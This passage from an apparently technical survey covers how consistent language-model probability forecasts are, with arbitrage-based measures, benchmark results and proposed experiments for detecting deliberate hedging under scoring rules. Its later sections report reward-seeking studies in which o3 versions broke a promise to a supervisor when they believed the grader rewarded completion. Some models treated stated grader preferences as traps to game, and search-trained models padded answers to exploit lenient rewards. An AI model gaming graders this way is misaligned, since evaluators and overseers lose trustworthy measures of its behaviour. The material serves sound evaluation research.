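Suppose one system's differences are +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3 for the three wordings, while another's are +0.3 each time. Any single wording would show a gap of the same size for both. To estimate the persistent contradiction, Potash's method squares the average difference and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings. It then sets any negative result to zero and takes the square root. The estimate is 0 for the unstable system and 0.3 for the consistent one. In practice, Potash averages the squares and variances over many questions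 before taking the square root, because three answers to one question are too few.

A developer can reduce random variation by asking a question several times and averaging the answers, but a persistent contradiction remains no matter how many times they ask.

### Testing the whole set at once

Each of these measures is applied to one small set of questions at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead search for the best combination of bets across all the forecasts. They also limit the bettor differently, by keeping prices fixed and capping the total stake at one unit.

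A stake of *b* on an event with forecast *p* costs *bp* and pays *b* if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The evaluator lists every possible outcome in enough detail to settle all the questions, and then calculates

max over stakes with Σ|*bᵢ*| ≤ 1 of min over outcomes *j* of Σ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*),

where *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. In words, the bettor looks for the stakes with the best worst-case profit. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

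In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, but their forecasts add up to only 78.33%, which is 3.34 points below the forecast for the wide range. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts cancel out no matter what the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, or 0.01113 per unit staked.

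Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit equals the smallest *d* for which the evaluator could make all the forecasts coherent by moving each of them by no more than *d*. In the stock example, the evaluator could do this by raising the forecasts for the narrow ranges and lowering the forecast for the wide one, each by 1.113 percentage points.

Rounding a coherent system's forecasts to whole percentages moves each forecast by at most half a percentage point, so it can create a profit of at most 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers the limit to 0.00005.

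For an event and its opposite, the profit per unit staked is half the gap between the sum of their probabilities and 100%, so 50%/60% and 89%/1% both give 0.05. This profit is not comparable with the log-market profit, which is a better measure for an evaluator who cares about errors near 0% and 100%.

Testing the whole set can reveal contradictions that testing pairs of events would miss. Suppose a system gives each of three events a 50% chance and gives every pair a 0% chance of both happening. Each pair is consistent on its own, because the two events could be opposites, with exactly one of them happening. But if the second and third events are both the opposite of the first, they must happen together whenever the first doesn't, which is 50% of the time, and the system gives that a 0% chance.

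The bettor can exploit this by staking a sixth of a unit against each event and a sixth on each pair. If none or all three of the events happen, the profit is 1/4. If one or two happen, it is 1/12. So the bettor is guaranteed a profit of at least 1/12 per unit staked.

No other bets can guarantee more, because moving every forecast by 1/12 makes the set coherent. Each event then has a chance of 5/12 and each pair a chance of 1/12. These chances are consistent with exactly one event happening three quarters of the time and exactly two happening the rest of the time.

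If the evaluator knows that the events exclude each other, as with three candidates for one office, the questions about pairs are unnecessary. The bettor can stake a third of a unit against each candidate and earn at least 1/6. Telling the program about every known link can therefore double the measured contradiction even when the forecasts stay the same.

Andrews explains that a list of separate rules can't replace this test. By de Finetti's theorem, forecasts that allow no guaranteed profit always fit some probability distribution, so if the program finds no such profit, no other consistency test of the same forecasts can find a contradiction.

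Adding a question can never lower the bettor's profit, because the bettor can ignore it, so systems are comparable only if they answered the same set. The profit also depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. If an evaluator combines two unrelated sets of questions, the profit is the larger of the two separate profits, so fifty unrelated contradictions of the same size give the same result as one. It therefore makes sense to report the whole-set profit together with the average over many small checks.

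The list of outcomes can also become too long. If the return on each of four days can fall into one of four ranges, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, which a computer handles easily. But 20 yes-or-no questions with no logical links have more than a million combinations. An evaluator with hundreds of questions would need to divide them into smaller linked groups first.

### Zero profit without good forecasts

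Andrews and Sarkar give an extreme example of a coherent but useless forecaster, one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It answers every question about returns with 0% or 100%, and all its answers fit that outcome, so asking more questions will never reveal a contradiction.

Removing contradictions can also make forecasts worse. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts by repeatedly generating each question's negation and reconciling the answers. After four rounds, the average profit on Negation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the average profit on Cond rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

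## How consistent current language models are

Language models range from almost perfectly consistent to plainly contradictory, even on the same simple questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the 14 events that can be formed from four ranges of a stock's next-day return. The average arbitrage profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 0.002 per unit staked, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199.

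On average, an evaluator could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts coherent by changing each one by at most 0.2 percentage points, but would have to change Mistral's by up to 20 points. An error of 0.2 points is like giving an event and its opposite a 50.2% chance each, and an error of 20 points is like giving them 70% each.

The test covered two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, then asked one question. Each question started a new session, so a model could not see its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar chose this setup to mimic ordinary use, in which different questions come up in separate conversations.

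GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, still contradicted itself regularly. A bettor could make at least 0.001 against it on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 0.01 on six, far more than rounding could produce.

Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score. Daily returns are so hard to predict that the task leaves little room for skill. If these returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who gave the same probabilities for every stock would average about 0.205. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order.

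### What makes contradictions larger

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may react differently. Adding questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall by more than one standard deviation, raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's profit in the basic test.

Extra questions give the bettor more opportunities, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight events. Four were the ranges for one stock, and the other four each combined a range for that stock with a range for the other stock. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations made up one of the single ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different range. The average profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher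 in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

The linked sets impose one more equation on the forecasts, so a forecaster with equally large errors in both kinds of set would be easier to exploit in the linked ones. The difference therefore does not prove that the model reasons worse about closely linked events.

For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the next-day figure. Those prompts also asked the model to assume that the stock would still be listed, and this added complexity may explain part of the difference.

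Other parts of the prompt also affected profit. It fell when the researchers told the model how many of the 60 past returns lay in each range, and rose sharply when they told the model to count them itself and then apply its judgment. Naming the company raised profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. This is probably because the model interprets the extra material separately for each question, and not always in the same way.

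Most of the irrelevant remarks tested also increased the contradictions, in the worst cases about tenfold. The remarks with the largest effects were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or a morning coffee, had a smaller effect. The same remark accompanied every question, so it could have raised the forecasts for both an event and its opposite, making them add up to more than 100%. Evaluators should therefore keep such remarks out of prompts unless they want to test the effect.

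### Asking linked questions together or apart

Contradictions almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt. The remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing events with looser links made the contradictions larger than asking about each event separately did. The benefit therefore seems to come from prompts that show how the questions are linked, not just from asking several at once.

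*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar difference on questions from ForecastBench. It tested whether a bettor could exploit a model's answers about reworded, opposite or nested events, with ten scenarios of each kind. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the bettor succeeded more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in a single dialogue, the bettor succeeded in 10% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 against Gemma 4 31B. These figures measure how often the bettor could profit rather than how much, so they can't be compared with the stock-market profits.

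The difference was small in a test of newer models. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described imaginary people and asked models how likely various statements about them were. One person was a keen birdwatcher, and the model judged how likely he was to belong to a birdwatching club, to drive a truck for a living, and to do both. The chance of both can't exceed the chance of driving a truck.

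Jhang subtracted each model's forecast for the less likely of two statements from its forecast that both were true. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the result was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the questions were asked separately than when they were asked together. These increases are below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Even with separate questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave "both" a lower average probability than the less likely statement, so the increases don't mean that the models usually broke the rule that two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is.

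Training on text may be one cause of contradictions between sessions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a model that learns from two groups of authors, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. If the groups are equally large, and 60% of the first group but 40% of the second write formally, a perfect imitator would assign the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one.

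Both answers correctly predict what the text would contain, but a bettor could buy at 40% and sell at 60%. More text of the same kind would not remove the difference. Developers train chatbots further after this stage, so the proof does not directly cover finished products. In Dragonevskiy's tests of small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), answers to questions in the same format were nearly coherent, but across different formats and negations a bettor could make up to 0.15 per unit staked.

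Separate sessions are the right choice for measuring how consistent a system will be when people ask one question at a time, and many benchmarks collect forecasts this way. Asking all the questions together is better for getting forecasts to act on, or for testing whether a system can apply the rules of probability when the links between questions are visible. But it also gives the system the information it would need to coordinate its answers for a better score, so an evaluator who suspects hedging needs both formats.

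A model can also be consistent within one conversation because it sticks to its first answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "yes" or "no" as the model's own first answer, then measured how likely the model was to answer "yes" to the second question.

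The inserted word shifted the second answer, even though it gave no new evidence about chess. In every model, most of the effect depended on a single pattern of internal activity that was the same for all subjects, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. The models gave one-word answers without reasoning first, and the questions were not forecasts, so the effect on a careful forecaster may be smaller.

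Evaluators have reason to vary the order of linked questions, because the order may affect a system's forecasts. A system might give an event 70% and then its opposite 30%, but when asked about the opposite first, give the opposite 55% and the event 45%. Each conversation is coherent, yet the forecast for the event has changed by 25 points. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled the events when they asked about several at once, but an evaluator also has to compare the answers from different orders to notice this problem.

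### Repeated questions and longer reasoning

Averaging repeated answers barely improved GPT-OSS-120B's consistency, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five attempts. Averaging helped much more in an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who used GPT-5.1 with web search to answer ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs reduced violations by 42% for probabilities that should sum to 100% and by 53% for nested events. It also improved the Brier score by 6.6%. An evaluator can ask a sample of questions twice to check whether the answers vary enough to make averaging worth trying.

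Potash measured how much contradiction remains after allowing for this kind of variation, using seven models from 2026. In one of the problems, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each has been right before. The model estimates the chance that the plant will close (the correct answer is 30.7%), the chance that one of the newspapers is careful (25.8%), and the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful (11.4%) or careless (37.4%). The correct answers are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each question went to the model in a separate call.

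The table shows the difference, in log-odds, between the direct forecasts and the forecasts implied by the other answers. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces as it reasons.

| Model | Average difference | Persistent contradiction | Variation between wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
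| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The two most consistent models had average differences of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The estimate of persistent contradiction can be larger than the average difference because it gives more weight to large contradictions. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most problems but far off on a few, whichever wording Potash used. These estimates are rough, and those for Claude Opus, Grok and GLM are compatible with zero.

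Gemini and GLM had the same average difference, but GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, while many of Gemini's stayed the same. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. The two most consistent models used the fewest tokens, and when a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more consistent.

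But allowing a model to reason at all can make a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also tested how well models update probabilities as evidence arrives. In one task, a model had to use the results of up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it was studying. The prompt contained all the probabilities needed to calculate the answer.

Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was, on average, more than 30 points below the exact answer. With reasoning, newer models came very close to it. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had never run. Once it could run Python code, it ran a real one and came close to the correct answer. Models therefore seem to need enough computation for the problem, but computation beyond that doesn't visibly improve consistency.

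### Questions that require judgment

Models did best in Potash's test on problems they could solve with arithmetic. When the prompt gave every number, no model's average difference exceeded 0.055 on problems about newspapers or machine faults. The differences were largest when the prompt described reliability only in words, such as "usually", and the event required several separate claims to be true. On those problems, the average difference ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

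Yuan and colleagues found much larger contradictions on real forecasting questions, which also require judgment. GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by a root-mean-square average of 22 percentage points, equivalent to giving both 61%. The gap was 28 points for prediction-market questions and 13 for questions from data series. For sets of three or more options, it was 47 points. Forecasts for nested events were more consistent, and the average drop was about 2 points where the probability should have stayed the same or risen.

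A root-mean-square average gives extra weight to large gaps. If 5% of the pairs missed by the full 100 points and the rest were perfect, the average would also be 22. A few badly written opposites could account for much of the total, so an evaluator should look at the individual gaps before concluding that a system is generally inconsistent. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better on the same questions.

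### Whether consistency is a sign of accuracy

If consistent systems were reliably more accurate, evaluators could use consistency to judge forecasts about 2030 today. Paleka and colleagues tested this idea in *Consistency Checks* with eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They ran some models both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most of the resulting forecasters answered 5,000 sets of linked questions, 500 for each of the ten checks. The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on the original questions, which had already resolved.

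Language models often contradicted themselves. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks built from questions on forecasting platforms. Across all ten checks, the average arbitrage profit available against its forecasts was 0.06, the same as if it had given both an event and its opposite a 62% chance.

Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 for platform questions when consistency was measured with the frequentist metric, and 0.49 for questions from news articles when it was measured with arbitrage profit. The table shows all four combinations of question source and metric. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

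| Check | Arbitrage, platforms | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platforms | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
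| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The Cond and CondCond checks compare the probability of several events all happening with a chain of conditional forecasts. Scores on these two checks were the best predictors of accuracy. A system that answers 50% to everything fails three checks, including these two. The Negation check is much easier to write, but on news questions the forecasters that did better on it were slightly less accurate.

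The correlations are uncertain because they come from only 14 forecasters on platform questions and 12 on news questions. Treating the forecasters as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.95 for the higher correlation and −0.12 to 0.83 for the lower one. The true uncertainty is greater because several forecasters used the same model with different instructions. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that scored worse than always answering 50% would, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

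Better models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. To check this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on part of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 for platform questions and 0.38 for news questions, so consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than general knowledge did.

Andrews and Sarkar's correlation of 0.91 is higher, but it comes from a single narrow task in which good forecasts differ little. Contradictions worsen the Brier score directly. By the geometric argument of de Finetti's theorem, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would improve its average Brier score by at least 0.003, whatever the stocks did. The best and worst models' average scores differed by only 0.019, so part of the correlation comes from how the score is calculated. Some models' training data also extended past the test dates,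 which may have improved their accuracy.

Consistency can also help find unreliable answers from a single model. In all seven of Potash's models, larger contradictions correlated with larger errors, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers that differed by more than 0.5 had two to five times the error of those that differed by at most 0.1. Some of this is unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong.

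A contradiction between a model's answers does not show which answer is wrong. When a model's answers disagreed strongly, the forecast implied by its conditional answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

These correlations do not mean that making a system more consistent will make it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues removed every measured contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts in two ways. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, but having an untrained language model reconcile them worsened it by 4.0%.

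The researchers also trained a model to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each one. It left 10–17% of the contradictions unresolved but improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the written reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the evidence behind the forecasts, not from making them consistent.

Training for accuracy does not improve every kind of consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to forecast, and the model's average arbitrage profit on the ten checks fell by 15%. The profit fell by 75% on the And check and by 67% on Consequence, but rose on Negation.

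A forecaster can be coherent but useless, for example if it is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. Dragonevskiy found something similar after training small models with a penalty whenever a bettor could profit from their answers. The training cut the profit on negations to about a hundredth of its original level, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers.

Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved that problem in the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, became almost perfectly coherent partly by being nearly certain about most questions. An evaluator who reports a low arbitrage profit should therefore also show how the forecasts are spread between 0% and 100%, because constant 50% answers and near-certainty can both produce a low profit.

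## Testing whether a model hedges on purpose

A model can contradict itself frequently even if it isn't trying to protect its score. Suppose it favours candidate A in 60% of runs and candidate B in the rest, and an evaluator asks "Will A win?" and "Will B win?" in separate sessions. The model answers "yes" to both 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and "no" to both another 24%, so it contradicts itself on 48% of pairs by chance.

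Counting contradictions can't show that a model hedges on purpose. The evaluator has to show that the model's answers would change if the scoring scheme changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a similar standard, calling a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about what a grader prefers cause its behaviour.

### The chance rate of contradiction

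If a model answers "yes" for A in a share *a* of sessions and "yes" for B in a share *b*, separate sessions produce contradictions at a rate of

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A model that favours the same candidate in 90% of runs contradicts itself 18% of the time, and this falls to 2% if it favours the same candidate in 99% of runs. A general tendency to say "yes" makes contradictions more common. A model that says "yes" to A in 80% of runs and to B in 60% contradicts itself 56% of the time, mostly by saying "yes" to both.

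An evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* by asking each question many times, but has to do the calculation separately for each pair. A model that always backs A in half the elections and always backs B in the other half never contradicts itself. But its overall share of "yes" answers is 50% for both kinds of question, and putting those shares into the formula would wrongly predict contradictions on half the pairs.

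In separate sessions, one answer can't influence the other, so the observed rate of contradictions should match the chance rate whatever the model's reasons. This holds even for a model that says "yes" to everything, where both rates are 100%. In a shared session, the model can see both questions, which should make consistency easier. If contradictions are more common there than in separate sessions, random variation is unlikely to explain the increase.

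### Three explanations

Random variation, the simplest explanation for contradictory answers, doesn't fit every model. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself about stock returns even though 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts.

A model trained on one question at a time and rewarded for right answers may learn to say "no" to anything unlikely. In a three-candidate race without a clear favourite, it then says "no" when asked whether each candidate will win. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one can also select for this habit without noticing.

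The remaining explanation is a response to the scoring scheme, which is the only one that amounts to hedging on purpose.

| Explanation | What the model needs during the test | What an evaluator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Neither the linked question nor the score | Contradictions at the chance rate in separate sessions, and the same rate under every scoring rule |
| Habit from training | Neither the linked question nor the score | The same pattern of answers in run after run, under every scoring rule |
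| Response to the score | Sight of both linked questions, and knowledge or a good guess of the score | More contradictions when the rule rewards them, and only on linked pairs |

One model can show all of these patterns at once. A model could also have learned in training to react to pass marks, without working anything out during the test. This would still count as responding to the score, because the model's answers would depend on the scoring rule.

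A model could hedge without seeing both questions together. If it knows that its test contains opposite questions, it could always say "yes", even in sessions that share no information. To rule this out, the evaluator should not mention in the separate sessions that the questions are linked.

### An experiment with linked and unlinked pairs

The evaluator needs many elections in which exactly one of two candidates will win and the model is unsure which. Hedging gains almost nothing if the model is already certain. Each pair of questions serves as a small test of its own, and the prompt states one of three rules:

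- The score is the average number of right answers.
- The model passes if at least one of its two answers is right, which is a 50% pass mark.
- The model passes only if both answers are right.

The evaluator makes each control pair by taking the question about A from one election and the question about B from another. The control pairs use the same questions as the linked pairs, but their answers can't contradict each other. The table shows the results when every election has a 60% favourite. "Backing the favourites" means answering "yes" for A and "no" for B.

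| Pair | Rule | Backing the favourites | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Average | 1.2 marks | 1.0 marks |
| Linked | At least one right | 60% pass | 100% pass |
| Linked | Both right | 60% pass | 0% pass |
| Unlinked | Average | 1.2 marks | 1.0 marks |
| Unlinked | At least one right | 84% pass | 76% pass |
| Unlinked | Both right | 36% pass | 24% pass |

Answering "yes" to both questions is the better choice only for linked pairs under the 50% pass mark. If a model responds to the score, matching answers ("yes" to both or "no" to both) should become more common there. If they become equally common on the unlinked pairs, the mention of a pass mark has probably just made the model say "yes" or "no" more often.

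The evaluator runs all six combinations in shared sessions, where both questions appear, and in separate sessions, where the prompt states the same rule but contains only one question. A real response to the links should appear only in the shared sessions.

The rule requires both answers to be right because wording alone can greatly change behaviour. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models that they would earn a share *t* of a mark for declining to answer, so they should answer only if their chance of being right was above *t*. With *t* at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But when Moon kept that line and raised *t* from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by only 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the jump to 91% could easily have concluded that the models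 were following the scoring rule.

The two pass rules differ by only a few words, so comparing them is safer than comparing a prompt that mentions passing with one that doesn't.

#### How many pairs the test needs

The evaluator needs about 690 linked pairs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in contradictions from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 pairs per rule, and detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,840.

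Subtracting the change on the unlinked pairs adds uncertainty. If the rate on unlinked pairs stays at 10%, detecting the same five-point rise takes about 1,250 pairs in each of the four groups. The test is also less sensitive when the chance rate is high. Detecting a rise from 48% to 53% takes about 1,570 pairs under each rule.

These figures assume that every pair concerns a different election. Asking about one election 690 times measures how the model's answers about that election vary, not how the model usually behaves. Using the same elections under each rule can reduce the number of pairs needed, because it removes differences in difficulty between the rules.

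#### Shared sessions and visible scoring rules

Models can spread their answers across the options when they see their earlier answers, even if nobody mentions a score. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in a single one. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but used all ten digits about equally often in a single conversation.

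The share of the model's most frequent answer fell from about 68% to 39% on hard factual questions but hardly changed on easy ones. The model therefore spreads its answers where it is unsure, which is also where hedging would help most. Armstrong found the opposite tendency, with models sticking to their first answer. Both effects can occur under any scoring rule, so the evaluator should compare shared sessions under different scoring rules, as well as comparing shared sessions with separate sessions.

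Stating the rule in the prompt may also let a capable model recognise the experiment. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted to see. A model that never hedges in this experiment might therefore still hedge on an ordinary benchmark.

Their alternative is to change what the model believes before the test. They fine-tune two copies on invented documents that describe opposite grader preferences, then give both copies the same task without mentioning the preferences. For linked questions, one set of documents could describe forecasting tests that reward the average score, and the other could describe tests with a 50% pass mark. This takes much more work than changing a prompt and requires access to fine-tuning.

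Reading the model's reasoning can help, but it can't replace the comparison. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, 30–32% of transcripts contained explicit reasoning about the grader, while 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader.

### Whether marks rise and fall together

The evaluator can also find hedging by measuring the correlation between the two marks in a pair. Consistent answers about A and B are either both right or both wrong, so the correlation is +1. When the answers contradict each other, exactly one earns a mark, so the correlation is −1. The correlation should be close to zero for unlinked questions of similar difficulty.

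If a share *c* of pairs are contradictory and the model gets a share *m* of all questions right, the correlation is

1 − *c*/(2*m*(1 − *m*)),

provided that the model does equally well on both questions in a pair. Putting the candidates in random order ensures this on average. With 60% of answers right, a contradiction rate of 10% gives a correlation of 0.79 and a rate of 15% gives 0.69. It becomes negative only above 48%. A negative sign is therefore a clear warning, but a model that hedges on a small share of pairs will only make the correlation less positive.

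For these yes-or-no pairs, the correlation adds little if the evaluator can already count contradictions. It is more useful when questions share a cause but have no logical link. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning, and two policies are each 90% likely to pass if A wins and 10% likely if B wins. Answering "yes" for one policy and "no" for the other is a hedge, even though the answers don't contradict each other.

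| Answers about the two policies | Average marks | Chance of at least one right | Correlation between marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "yes" | 1.16 | 67% | +0.63 |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.00 | 91% | −0.63 |

No consistency check would flag the second row. If the correlation turned negative only under a 50% pass mark, an evaluator would have good evidence of hedging.

Marks can also be correlated when the model isn't hedging. If some elections are easy and others hard, the marks within a pair will tend to match even when the model answers in separate sessions. A pattern in the answer key can also produce a correlation. In the Vietnamese exams that Nguyen and colleagues used, "true, true, false, false" was the correct sequence for 14.5% of the four-statement questions, compared with 6.25% in a balanced key. The evaluator should therefore check whether the correlation changes when the same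 questions are asked under a different scoring rule.

### What models do when they know the score

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests linked questions under different stated scores. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues called it unclear whether language models bet on shared causes. The available evidence comes from single questions and other kinds of task.

Most of the evidence suggests that models respond weakly to a stated scoring rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% for the smallest penalty and 99% for the largest. The models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered almost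 every question anyway. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence contained some of the information they needed. When the researchers applied the formula to it, GPT-5-mini's average score on very hard questions improved from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where declining every question scores zero. A developer could hedge in a similar way, using a short program that takes a model's forecasts, finds the linked pairs and chooses contradictory answers, even if the model itself never would.

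Moon also tested whether models fail to follow a threshold rule only because they don't know how likely they are to be right. The prompt gave the probability that an answer was correct and asked the model whether to submit it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 main model versions averaged 0.037. But Moon cites a study by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At the higher thresholds, they still scored no better than they would have by declining every question.

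Models can make poor choices even when the prompt includes the expected score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let three models either answer a question themselves or consult an expert for a penalty, and found that they consulted the expert even when this was certain to lower their score. Some prompts stated the expected score from consulting, while others contained unrelated text of the same length. An evaluator testing for hedging could also include prompts with unrelated text to check whether a longer prompt alone changes the answers.

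Incentives may affect verbal hedging, but the evidence is slight. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B hedged in three or four of 24 runs (12.5–16.7%) when the prompt promised praise for caution, and in one of 24 (4.2%) when it promised praise for confidence.

A model that doesn't adjust its answer to one question when the penalty changes seems unlikely to coordinate two answers to reach a pass mark. But Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Moon's main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

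The experiments by Højmark and colleagues provide the best reason to take that possibility seriously. They studied versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. After training on documents that described a grader rewarding task completion, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents described a grader rewarding honesty, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

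More reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely) therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the versions trained to cheat. These results show that a model's beliefs about scoring can strongly affect its behaviour. But the tasks involved a single choice or a coding style, so they don't show that a model would notice links between questions.

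### Models that learn to offer several answers

The evidence is better for habits that come from training. Several research teams have trained models to search for information and answer questions, and found that a lenient reward led the models to put several possibilities in one answer. This is hedging within a single question, much as saying "yes" to both candidates is hedging across two.

In *R1-Searcher* (2025), one reward counted an answer as right if the correct phrase appeared anywhere in it. The model often produced long answers that contained the phrase along with irrelevant material. A reward that required an exact match led to shorter answers. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes a similar problem with very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one, and switched to a score that also accounts for how much of the answer is wrong.

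Penalizing length is not always enough. *MaskSearch* (2025) first rewarded a model for the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in its reply, and the model added a lot of irrelevant text. The researchers then subtracted

0.2 × log₂(length of reply / (8 × length of correct answer)),

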